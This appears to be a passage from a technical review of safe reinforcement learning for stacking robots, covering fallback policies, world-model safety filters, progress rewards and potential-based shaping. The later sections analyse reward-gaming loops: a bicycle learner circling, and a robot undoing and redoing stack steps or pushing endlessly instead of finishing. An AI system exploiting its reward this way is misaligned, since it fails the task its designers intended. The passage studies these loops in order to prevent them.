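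For this to protect a real robot, at least one sampled model has to be close to the truth. With $k$ state variables, Vignola and colleagues can guarantee this with probability $1-\delta$ if the number of models is at least

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\left(1 - e^{-k(B^2/2 + \phi)}\right)}.$$

Here $B$ limits how far the truth can be from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the required match gets closer. For $k = 4$, $B = 2$, $\phi = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 490,000 models. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

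### Recorded failures

Some dangers are easier to record than to describe. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, gave a robot recordings of constraint violations before it began to learn its task. The robot uses them to train a danger predictor and a fallback policy that moves it away from predicted danger. The danger predictor estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

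$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if state $s_t$ is a violation and 0 otherwise. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the fallback policy acts instead.

In the main test on a real robot, the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a value of $0.55^5$, or 0.0503, which is just above the threshold, while one six steps ahead has a value of 0.028. An accurate predictor would therefore trigger the fallback policy five steps before a collision that is certain to happen, and three steps before one that has an even chance of happening.

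When the fallback policy overrides a proposed action, the policy that proposed it still has to learn from the result. Suppose the policy proposes moving the arm left, into an obstacle, and the fallback policy moves it right. Recovery RL stores the proposal "left" with the position where the arm ended up. The policy can then learn that proposing "left" doesn't bring the arm closer to a goal on the left. Without this relabeling, a simulated robot rarely completed its task. Recovery RL uses what happened after the override, whereas SPOT-Q assumes a target of zero for a blocked action.

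In one of the six simulated tasks, which resembles work with a stack, the robot had to lift a red block out from among others without tipping any block by 15 degrees or more. It learned from 20,000 recorded transitions, 363 of which contained a violation, though 1,000 transitions were enough for good performance. With a fallback policy that planned ahead using a learned model, Recovery RL had more successes and fewer violations than every method it was compared with.

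The real robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive and delicate arms. Using only an overhead camera image, it had to bring the tip of its instrument to within 2 millimeters of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method three times and scored the results as (successes + 1) / (violations + 1). Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method.

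The ratio of successes to violations can hide how many violations happened. With one added to each count, a robot with 300 successes and 30 violations scores 9.7, and one with 20 successes and a single violation scores 10.5, although the first had thirty times as many violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues also plotted successes and violations separately, and on the real robot Recovery RL generally did better on both.

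The comparison covers only violations during the learning phase. Before that, the researchers had repeatedly placed the instrument at random positions and steered it toward the nearest obstacle. Of the 6,000 transitions they recorded, 649 contained a violation. The arm hit plastic obstacles at this stage so that it would hit them less often later. This is reasonable if the contacts are gentle and the obstacles are cheap, but nobody could collect hundreds of examples of an arm striking a person.

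Even with these recordings, the predictor missed some dangers. Every violation on the real robot happened while the fallback policy was inactive, because the predictor had rated the action as safe. In the simulated block task, the fallback policy was already in control in more than 95% of the violations, so either the predictor had triggered it too late or it could not prevent the accident. More recordings of near misses might help the predictor detect the dangers it missed. Preventing the violations that occurred under the fallback policy would require triggering it earlier or improving it.

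Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, let these early accidents happen in a simulator. They first trained a fallback policy to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, or to keep a drone level and within bounds. The simulator could start the cart or drone in any situation, however close to an accident. A second policy then learned to reach different positions, and the fallback policy could take over when needed. The idea is that a drone tips over in the same way wherever it is, so a policy that can keep it level should also work in places the drone has never visited.

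The switch depends mainly on how long the fallback policy would need to return to a stable state, averaged over the worst tenth of predicted outcomes. In the best setting for the cart, the fallback policy took over when this time exceeded 70 steps and kept control until it fell below 30. The cart made no mistakes in any run when both thresholds were 30, but it reached few of its goals, and it made many mistakes when both were 70. The drone did best with equal thresholds, so a setting that is safe for one machine may not suit another.

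No cart run had more than 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and no drone run had more than 7 in a million. Some runs had none. Protection lowered the share of goals the cart reached to about 70%, compared with 98% for an unprotected learner, partly because some goals lay close to the edge of the track. The protected drone reached nearly as many goals as an unprotected one.

Most of the variation came from the first phase. One of the four fallback policies for the cart allowed no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst allowed more than 25 in a run. Every mistake with the cart happened after the fallback policy had taken over. In a typical case, the networks that estimated the policy's prospects disagreed sharply just before the mistake, which suggests that it had little practice in such states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using this disagreement as an extra warning. They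 ran both phases in simulation, so their results don't show what happens when the real machine differs from the one the fallback policy practiced on.

### Imagined failures

A robot can also learn its own simulator, called a world model, from recorded experience. The model predicts what would follow from an action. The robot can fail in this simulator as often as necessary, but someone still has to judge which predicted outcomes are bad.

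ReQueST, which Siddharth Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2019, relies on a person to identify danger. It searches the world model for behavior whose rating would be especially informative, shows that behavior to the person, and trains a reward model on the ratings. It then uses the improved reward model to find the next examples. Because the behavior is simulated, the person can rate a crash as bad without the robot having to crash.

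The search is slow, and the person has to stay available throughout. DROPJ, the successor introduced in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), replaces the search with a few minutes of driving. A person drives a car inside the world model and deliberately visits unsafe states. The program then cuts the recording into short clips and shows them in pairs. The person labels each clip as safe or unsafe and, if both are safe, also picks the better one.

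The answers become numbers for training. With the weights that Kazantzidis and colleagues give as an example, a safe clip gets a label of 1 against an unsafe one. The better of two safe clips gets 0.75, and two unsafe clips get 0.5 each. The reward model predicts the probability that the person prefers the first clip as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips. A label of 0.75 calls for a difference in reward of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. No finite difference produces a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart. One drawback is that this simple version counts any two unsafe clips as equally good, even if one shows a wheel on the grass and the other a long drive across it. A fuller version lets the designer rank dangers by severity.

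Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ with real users on a racing game and on a harder version with potholes and other cars. Letting people play inside the world model greatly reduced the computation needed for training. Asking users for reasons as well as preferences could make the car significantly safer, though it sometimes performed worse. These were games, so the evidence doesn't extend to physical robots.

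DROPJ also needs records of real failures, because a world model with no data on falling cups has no basis for predicting how one falls. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including data from past accidents or controlled ones, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain. The model can learn the physics of the fall from the plastic cup, and the person judging the simulated clip knows that porcelain would break.

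*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model while the robot works. The robot's policy proposes a short series of movements, and its video component generates a rough picture of the likely result. A small neural network, the danger predictor, takes 32 milliseconds to assess the current view, the proposed movements and the predicted picture. If the risk is too high, the robot backs away and the policy makes a new proposal from there.

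This danger predictor, too, was trained on real and simulated accidents. Shan and colleagues altered successful demonstrations so that the robot would, for example, hit the table or let an object slip. They ran the altered movements, mostly in simulators, and labeled them by outcome. Of about 25,000 labeled examples, 7,392 were hazardous. For the staged tests on a real arm, they adapted the predictor with another 258 examples that people had checked.

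| Check before each series of movements | Hazardous trials, familiar tasks (simulated) | Hazardous trials, new tasks (simulated) | Staged hazards on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.8% | 43 of 60 |
| WAtcher without predicted pictures | 16.8% | Not given | 13 of 60 |
| WAtcher | 10.8% | 17.3% | 6 of 60 |

The predicted pictures clearly helped, especially with objects that slip or fall. A collision is often apparent from the arm's commanded position alone, whereas a fall is visible only in the result. In 400 simulated trials, a check using the scene's exact geometry reduced unwanted contacts from 52 to 11, but drops and slips only from 56 to 49. WAtcher reduced drops and slips to 25. Preventing drops and slips is more relevant for a stacking robot, since a tower topples when it loses support.

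Success rates on ordinary tasks barely changed, so the robot's safety did not come from inaction. The protection was weaker on new tasks, for which the danger predictor had no examples to learn from. Shan and colleagues tested policies that had already learned their tasks. A policy that is still learning would propose many more movements unlike anything in the training examples, and no one has measured how well the predictor would handle them.

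### When the world model is wrong

A robot that relies on a world model can have an accident if the model makes a wrong prediction. If the model predicts a clear path where there is an obstacle, a dangerous action looks acceptable. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, adds that planning can make the problem worse. A planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick actions for which the prediction is too optimistic.

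Being careful where a world model is uncertain can fail to keep a robot safe, because uncertainty measures can miss the model's errors. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. One existing safety filter, UNISafe, treats strong disagreement among the predictions of several networks as a sign of danger. The networks had all learned from drives without the slippery zone, so they made similar wrong predictions there, and their disagreement was no greater inside the zone than outside it. A second filter, ACoFi, checks whether the danger predictor's estimates are consistent from one step to the next. They remained consistent because the predictor had learned from the same faulty model. The car hit an obstacle with each filter.

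Cao and Bansal compare the model's prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. The size of the error determines how cautious the robot should be at the next step. The filter considers all states within a certain radius of the next predicted state and uses the lowest safety value among them. With a threshold of 0.15, the fallback policy takes over if some state within the radius has a safety value of 0.1, even if the predicted state's own value is 0.5.

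The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that adjusts a margin of error as new data arrives. The radius is large enough to cover a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the recent errors, and after each step the filter updates

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, the target $\alpha$ was 0.2 and the step size $\lambda$ was 0.05. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each hit raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. An upper limit on the radius keeps the filter from considering states too far from the prediction to be realistic.

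In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal then tested their filter on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the model made only its ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. When they disturbed the model further, for example by feeding it old camera images, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures in that test, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stopped the arm.

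In a test on a real robot, the arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. The researchers replayed recorded movements, some of which would have missed the can, and counted how many misses each filter prevented. When the world model received images that were two thirds of a second old, the best rival filter prevented half as many failures as theirs. Because the movements were replays, the test did not show whether the robot could finish the job after an intervention.

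The mathematical guarantee limits only how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot has an accident. With the settings for the simulated arm, it allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step episode, and this bound approaches 30% in longer episodes. The guarantee also assumes that the new episode resembles those the researchers used to set the upper limit on the radius, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene.

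Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and offers no formal guarantee of safety. The car had to drive onto the slippery surface before the method could detect a prediction error, and it escaped because it still had time to steer away. If the first wrong prediction coincides with the accident, as when a cube drops through a hole under a cloth, the correction comes too late.

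## Rewarding progress and giving nothing for its reversal

SPOT's action mask lets the robot take the top cube off a half-built tower. The robot can learn to avoid this only if the reward depends on the state of the tower as well as on whether the grasp succeeds.

Rewarding partial towers is an older idea than SPOT. In their 2017 experiments with human demonstrations, Nair and colleagues compared a reward for the finished stack alone with one that gave, at every time step, the number of blocks in their target positions minus one. For stacks of four, the median success rate of their main method was 1% with the finished-stack reward and 91% with the per-block reward. For stacks of six, it was 4% even with the per-block reward. The per-block reward drops at the next time step if a block falls out of place, so it needs no special rule for accidents. SPOT needs such a rule because it rewards successful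 actions, some of which cause accidents.

### From success to progress

Hundt and colleagues start from the kind of reward that VPG used. Each action belongs to a sub-task $\phi$ (pushing, grasping or placing), and an indicator $\mathbb{1}_a$ equals 1 if the action succeeded and 0 if it failed. The base reward is

$$R_{\text{base}} = W(\phi)\,\mathbb{1}_a,$$

where $W$ is a weight that the designer chooses according to how difficult and important the sub-task seems. SPOT uses 0.1 for a push and 1 for a grasp or a placement. The gripper's sensor determines whether a grasp succeeded. A push succeeds if it moves an object, and a placement succeeds only if the stack gets higher or the row gets longer.

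The progress function $\mathcal{P}(s)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that reaches 1 when the task is complete. For a tower, it is the height of the stack divided by the required height, and for a row, the length divided by the required length. For clearing a table, it compares the number of objects, or of occupied pixels, with the total. For navigation, it compares the remaining distance with the initial distance. Hundt and colleagues call such measures "sparse and approximate". Progress on a four-cube tower rises in steps of 0.25, and a crooked stack counts as much as a straight one. Where no simple formula exists, a learned model may be able to estimate progress from images.

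A second indicator, $\mathbb{1}_{\text{SR}}$, equals 1 if $\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1}) \ge \mathcal{P}(s_t)$ and 0 if progress has fallen. The letters stand for situation removal, which in training also includes a physical reset of the scene. Multiplying the base reward by this indicator gives

$$R_{\text{SR}} = \mathbb{1}_{\text{SR}}\,R_{\text{base}}.$$

A successful action that leaves progress unchanged, such as picking up a loose cube, keeps its full reward. The progress reward then scales the result by how much of the task is complete:

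$$R_{\mathcal{P}} = \mathcal{P}(s_{t+1})\,R_{\text{SR}}.$$

This rewards the level of progress after the action, not the increase. Grasping a loose cube receives a reward of 0.25 when only the base cube is in place and 0.75 when the stack is three cubes high, although neither grasp changes the stack.

The robot can compute all these rewards as soon as it has acted, but none of them takes account of what happens later. Hundt and colleagues therefore add a trial reward, which the program works out backward from the end of the trial:

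$$R^{\text{trial}}_t = \begin{cases} r_t + \gamma R^{\text{trial}}_{t+1} & \text{if } r_t > 0 \text{ and } t < N,\\ 2r_t & \text{if } t = N,\\ 0 & \text{if } r_t = 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward for the action at step $t$ (any of the rewards above), $N$ is the last step of the trial, and $\gamma$ is 0.65. Each action receives its own reward plus a discounted share of later rewards. If an action earned zero, the actions before it receive no share of the rewards earned after it.

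### A trial of eight actions

Suppose the robot needs to build a tower of four cubes and starts with one as the base, so progress begins at 0.25. Its only mistake is a grasp that picks up a cube but knocks the stack down to its base. All sub-task weights are 1, and the trial reward builds on the progress reward.

| Action | Height afterward | Base reward | Zero on reversal | Progress reward | Trial reward |
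|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grasp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2. Place | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3. Grasp, stack falls | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Place | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.70 |
| 5. Grasp | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| 6. Place | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.08 |
| 7. Grasp | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.05 |
| 8. Place | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The base reward is the same for all eight actions, including the one that wrecked the stack. The trial reward of the last placement is twice its progress reward, or 2. The grasp before it gets $0.75 + 0.65 \times 2 = 2.05$, and the same calculation continues back to action 4, which gets 1.70. Action 3 earned zero, so action 2 gets only its own 0.5.

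Actions 2 and 4 both raised the stack to two cubes and earned the same progress reward, but the trial reward is more than three times as high for action 4, which led to a finished tower. The trial reward is meant to account for mistakes that show up late. In an example from Hundt and colleagues, the robot places the second cube slightly off center, grasps a third, and topples the stack when it tries to place it. With the numbers used here, the off-center placement would get $0.5 + 0.65 \times 0.5 = 0.825$, about half of what action 4 gets.

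But the trial reward depends only on the order of events, not on what caused them. In the eight-action trial, the cube from action 2 may have been perfectly centered, and the clumsy grasp alone may have caused the fall, but the placement still loses its share of the later reward. Over many trials, well-centered placements should receive more reward because fewer falls follow them, but the learner needs enough trials for the bad luck to average out.

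The trial reward also counts future rewards that Q-learning already includes in its target as a discounted estimate. The SPOT pseudocode adds this estimate to whichever reward is in use. With the trial reward, the target for action 7 becomes $2.05 + 0.65 \times 2 = 3.35$, which counts the final placement twice. In an unbroken run of successes, ignoring the doubling at the end, a reward $k$ steps ahead has weight $(k+1)\gamma^k$ instead of $\gamma^k$. The next reward therefore has weight 1.3 instead of 0.65, which is more than the present reward's weight of 1.

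The grasp that toppled the stack earns no reward, like an empty grasp, but its Q-value is still positive because the robot is holding a cube and can still finish the tower. If the robot makes no further mistakes, action 4 has a Q-value of 1.53 under the progress reward, so the toppling grasp has a Q-value of $0.65 \times 1.53 = 0.99$. A grasp that picked up a loose cube and left the stack standing would have had a Q-value of 1.58. The robot therefore learns to prefer the careful grasp without ever being punished for the clumsy one.

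### Successful actions that do damage

A placement that topples the stack earns nothing even under the base reward, because it has not made the stack higher. The reversal rule therefore changes the reward only for grasps and pushes. Their success tests do not check the stack, so a firm grip on a cube counts as a successful grasp whether the cube came from the table or the middle of the stack. When Hundt and colleagues trained SPOT on the real arm, stacks sometimes toppled during successful grasps and pushes.

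Without the rule, undoing work can pay better than finishing it. Suppose the stack is two cubes high, and the robot repeatedly takes off the top cube and puts it back. The base reward pays 1 for every grasp and, since the stack grows from one cube to two, 1 for every placement. With $\gamma = 0.65$, going on like this forever is worth

$$1 + 0.65 + 0.65^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.65} \approx 2.86.$$

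Finishing the tower takes four more actions. If no reward follows the end of the trial, finishing is worth only $1 + 0.65 + 0.65^2 + 0.65^3 \approx 2.35$, so a perfect learner would never do it.

In one simulated run with the base reward, the robot kept grasping an object and putting it back in the same spot. Its grasps succeeded 99% of the time, but it did not complete a single trial, even after people reset the scene by hand. Hundt and colleagues do not expect more training to help, because nothing in the base reward discourages grasping at the top of the stack.

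Under the reversal rule, taking off the top cube earns 0 and putting it back earns 1. Repeating this forever is worth $0.65/(1-0.65^2) \approx 1.13$, less than half the value of finishing, so the robot no longer has an incentive to do it.

### What each reward achieved

Hundt and colleagues tested the rewards in simulation on towers of four cubes and on rows of four, with the mask turned off. Each learner trained for 20,000 actions. Every entry in the table gives the lower and higher results from only two runs.

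| Reward | Towers completed | Efficiency, towers | Rows completed | Efficiency, rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2–13% | 1–2% | 0–13% | 0–1% |
| Zero on reversal | 90–95% | 8–23% | 94–98% | 19–43% |
| Progress | 98% | 38–52% | 96–98% | 34–57% |
| Trial | 95–97% | 30–32% | 74–87% | 11–20% |

With the base reward, the robot completed about 7% of its trials on average and 13% in its best run, and it needed more than 200 actions for each. Giving zero for reversals raised the average over both tasks to 94%. Two runs are enough to establish an effect of this size, but they do not separate the effect of the zero reward from that of the physical reset that goes with it in training. Hundt and colleagues conclude that situation removal "dramatically decreases *progress reversal*", but they report completion rates and efficiencies, not counts of how often the stacks fell.

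Scaling the reward by progress raised completion from 94% to 97%, a difference that could be due to chance. Average efficiency rose from 23% to 45%. This gain is more convincing, at least for towers, where the worse run with the progress reward was well ahead of the better run without it. For rows, the ranges overlap. An efficiency of 45% corresponds to about 11 actions per trial, although the paper's text gives 20.

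The trial reward did worse than the simpler progress reward on both tasks, especially on rows. The robot completed 80% of rows on average, with an efficiency of 16%, taking about 25 actions where four would have been enough. One possible reason is that cubes in a row stand on the table, so a slightly misplaced cube does not bring down the next one. Few mistakes then cause failures later, which is when the trial reward would help, but it still withholds credit from good placements that happen to come before an unrelated failure.

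Adding the mask and the zero-reward update put the trial reward ahead of the progress reward on towers, but the progress reward stayed ahead on rows. The trial reward completed every tower in both runs at 45–51% efficiency, while the progress reward completed 96–100% at 25–45%. On rows, the progress reward completed 98–100% at 62–68% efficiency, compared with 94% at 25–34% for the trial reward. When the researchers moved the trained policies to the real arm, the two rewards did equally well on towers. On rows, the progress reward completed all trials and the trial reward 90%, with almost the same efficiency. This pattern fits the idea that looking ahead helps most when cubes rest on one another, but so few runs provide only weak evidence.

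Hundt and colleagues also tried the most conventional way of giving earlier actions credit for a result, which is to discount the final reward by one factor of $\gamma$ per step:

$$R^{D}_t = \gamma R^{D}_{t+1}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the learner built stacks of two or three cubes, but it did not build a stack of four within 20,000 actions, with or without the mask. The mask improved grasping far more than placement, which succeeded 45% of the time without the mask and 48% with it.

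The eight-action trial shows one weakness of this reward. If the final placement earns 1, the grasp that toppled the stack gets $0.9^5 = 0.59$, and the sound placement just before it gets $0.9^6 = 0.53$. The destructive action receives more credit because it happened later. If a trial ends with an action that earns nothing, every action in it gets zero, even the good ones. Hundt and colleagues expect that the discounted reward would work with orders of magnitude more training, which is practical in a simulator but hardly on a real arm.

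The trial reward avoids both problems, but it requires some intermediate rewards, which can be sparse. Hundt and colleagues name this requirement as SPOT's main limitation.

### The price of a push

A poor choice of sub-task weights can greatly reduce how often the robot completes its task. With the progress reward and the full SPOT method, the robot completed 99% of its trials when a push had a weight of 0.1, but only 27% when a push had a weight of 1, the same as a grasp.

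Hundt and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the rewards suggest a likely cause. A push succeeds whenever it moves an object, and a push far from the stack never reverses progress, so the robot can repeat it indefinitely. Suppose the stack is three cubes high, so progress is 0.75. With a weight of 1, pushing a loose cube forever is worth $0.75/(1-0.65) \approx 2.14$. Grasping the last cube and placing it is worth $0.75 + 0.65 \times 1 = 1.40$, so the robot does better by never finishing. With a weight of 0.1, endless pushing is worth only 0.21. The two options are equal at a weight of about 0.65.

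The reversal rule does not prevent useless pushes, because they undo nothing. Scaling by progress increases the incentive to make them, since the reward for each push grows as the tower nears completion. A reward for the increase in progress would be zero for such a push, but it would also be zero for picking up a cube, which the robot must do before placing it.

Small changes to the weights seem to matter less. With the trial reward, no mask, and weights of 0.5 for a push, 1 for a grasp and 1.25 for a placement, the robot completed 97% of towers at 38% efficiency, compared with 96% and 31% for the standard weights. A designer still has to find suitable weights for each new task, and the only sign that they are wrong may be a robot that keeps pushing instead of finishing.

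### Spreading the reward over nearby pixels

VPG corrects the Q-value only at the pixel where the robot acted, although the same action one pixel to the side would probably have had the same result. *Learning Robotic Manipulation Tasks via Task Progress based Gaussian Reward* (Kumra, Joshi and Sahin, 2021) introduces RoManNet, which spreads the reward over the neighboring pixels. *Learning Multi-step Robotic Manipulation Policies from Visual Observation of Scene* (Kumra, Joshi and Sahin, 2022) describes a successor, PAC-RoManNet, which uses the same reward and also feeds the network its Q-value predictions for the previous action.

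Both systems start from a progress reward like SPOT's:

$$R_{tp} = W(\Phi)\,\mathcal{X}\,\mathcal{P},$$

where $\Phi$ is the type of action, $\mathcal{X}$ is 1 if the action succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the progress afterward. In RoManNet, the weight is 0.2 for a push and 1 for picking and placing. The program treats the reward as a picture that is zero everywhere except at the pixel where the robot acted, and blurs it with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped filter:

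$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left[(x/\sigma_x)^2 + (y/\sigma_y)^2\right]}.$$

The width $\sigma_x$, along the gripper's own $x$-axis, is twice $\sigma_y$. Each pixel's reward is then the larger of its original and blurred values.

Suppose a placement earns 0.75 and the blur's widths are 2 pixels and 1 pixel. Blurring alone would lower the reward at the center to 0.06, so the program keeps the original 0.75 there. The next pixel along the longer axis gets about 0.05 and the next one along the shorter axis about 0.04, which marks them as promising without giving them the full reward.

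The method assumes that neighboring positions give similar results. This is reasonable near the middle of a cube but less so near its edge, where a few millimeters can determine whether the next cube stays up. Kumra and colleagues still found that blurring the reward removed high Q-values right next to regions of low ones, which made the chosen positions more stable, and raised the success rate of actions in block stacking by 9% compared with the unblurred reward.

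RoManNet also stops later reward from flowing back through failures, but it does so inside the learning target:

$$y_t = R_t + \eta\,\gamma R_{t+1},$$

where $\eta$ is 1 if the action earned a reward and 0 if it earned none. An action that earns zero therefore has a target of exactly zero, whereas a toppling grasp in SPOT can still have a Q-value of 0.99 through the future term.

In the text of both papers, an action that reverses progress earns zero, but the printed formula has no term for this. Under the formula as printed, the grasp that knocked the stack down in the eight-action trial would earn $1 \times 1 \times 0.25 = 0.25$, because it succeeded and one cube was still in place. It would also receive a share of the next reward, since $\eta$ would be 1. A figure caption in the 2022 paper mentions only "a lower reward" for reversals, which would fit either version.

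Kumra and colleagues compared PAC-RoManNet with VPG and SPOT in simulation. The table gives action efficiency for towers of different heights, averaged over 30 runs for PAC-RoManNet.

| Tower height | VPG | SPOT | PAC-RoManNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 74% | 99% |
| 3 | 32% | 61% | 96% |
| 4 | 12% | 48% | 94% |
| 5 | 4% | 35% | 91% |

The efficiency of VPG and SPOT drops steeply as the tower grows, but PAC-RoManNet loses only eight percentage points between two cubes and five. The SPOT figure for four cubes agrees with the 45–51% that Hundt and colleagues measured themselves. On a real arm, after about four hours of training, PAC-RoManNet completed every tower of four at an efficiency of 88%. RoManNet had also completed every real tower, at an efficiency of 84%, and had reached 86% in simulation. SPOT's best result on a real arm was 61%.

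The newer systems had an advantage in the real-robot comparison. Their robot used a suction cup, which lifts a cube from above without needing room for fingers beside it, so it is less likely to knock over a neighboring stack. The robot could also choose among ten cubes. The suction cup cannot explain their lead in simulation, where the robot had a two-finger gripper. But the newer systems differ from SPOT in more than their reward. They also use different networks, and they adjust random exploration to the network's recent prediction errors, exploring less when the errors are small. In RoManNet, this adjustment alone improved stacking efficiency by 11%.

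The best evidence for the reward comes from tests that changed only the reward. Replacing a reward for success alone with the blurred progress reward improved the success rate in stacking by more than 25%. It made no real difference in clearing a cluttered bin, which Kumra and colleagues attribute to the task being short. Another reason may be that a removed object stays removed, so there is little progress to reverse.

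These tests changed the progress scaling, the blur and the treatment of reversals together, so they do not show how much the zero reward for reversals contributed or whether zero is the right value. The reward in *Hierarchical Visual Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation in Densely Cluttered Scenes* (2023) instead penalizes the robot for lost progress, so the grasp that knocked the stack from two cubes to one would receive a reward of −0.25.

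## Whether undoing progress should be punished

SPOT neither rewards nor punishes an action that undoes progress, a principle that Hundt and colleagues say encourages exploration. A penalty of −0.25 for a lost cube breaks with that principle. One reason to add such a penalty is that a robot rewarded for progress could otherwise collect the same reward repeatedly by undoing and redoing a step.

### Loops that pay

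In the classic case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a learner had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The learner rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each circle that led toward the goal.

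Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short row of positions. Each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A step forward and a step back then earn $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

The stacking robot fell into a similar loop under SPOT's base reward, when it kept grasping a cube and putting it back. The progress reward makes this loop less profitable, since lifting a cube off the stack earns zero, but putting it back still pays. Suppose the tower is three cubes high and needs one more. Lifting the top cube and replacing it forever is worth

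$$0 + 0.75\gamma + 0 + 0.75\gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{0.75\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

To finish, the robot grasps the object for a reward of 0.75 and then places it for a reward of 1, so the discounted return is $0.75 + \gamma$ if no reward follows the end of the trial.

| Discount factor | Lifting and replacing forever | Finishing the tower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| 0.785 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
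| 0.9 | 3.55 | 1.65 |
| 0.99 | 37.3 | 1.74 |

At SPOT's discount factor of 0.65, finishing the task is worth clearly more than repeatedly undoing and redoing progress. Above about 0.785, a perfect learner would never finish. For a tower of ten cubes with one still missing, the threshold is slightly lower, at about 0.77. SPOT's progress reward therefore avoids this loop only because the robot gives so little weight to future rewards, and raising the discount factor far enough for a longer task would bring the loop back.

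Ending the trial at the first reversal removes the loop of lifting and replacing a cube at any discount factor. Lifting the top cube is then worth 0, because the robot never gets to put it back. SPOT resets the scene after a reversal in training, but the learner must also stop counting future reward at that point. The SPOT pseudocode adds the discounted value of the next state to every stored transition, including reversals. If the stored image shows the robot holding the cube above the shortened stack, the network may value that position highly because it has learned from ordinary placements. It can therefore assign a high value to the loop even though the resets never let the robot complete it.

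Ending the trial also makes a reward of zero much harsher than it sounds, because the robot loses everything it could still have earned. At a discount factor of 0.65, a robot that finishes directly earns 1.40, while one that lifts the top cube, replaces it and then finishes earns 1.08, or 0.32 less. If the reversal ends the trial, the robot loses the whole 1.40.

A robot can also exploit a progress reward without undoing anything, for example by pushing endlessly when pushes are weighted too heavily. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, gives each completion bonus only once for this reason. The bulb stays in its socket once inserted, so if the bonus were repeated at every step, the robot would collect more reward by waiting for time to run out than by finishing. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*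 (2026) reports the same kind of failure in training. When the progress function itself was the reward, the success rate rose and then fell, while the total reward per episode kept increasing.

### Paying for the change in progress

These loops pay because the reward for going forward is larger than the cost of going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general remedy, known as potential-based shaping. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and adds to the task's own reward

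$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state after the action. Their theorem is that this addition never changes which policies are best.

The proof takes a few lines. Over a run of $T$ steps, the added rewards have a discounted total of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The same cancellation happens at every later state, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) points out that the last state's term tends to zero as the run continues forever, if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the robot starts, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change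 their order.

A tower-building trial ends after finitely many steps, and the potential term for the last state then depends on what the robot did. The usual solution, which *Event2Reward* (2026) also adopts, is to set the potential to zero once the trial is over.

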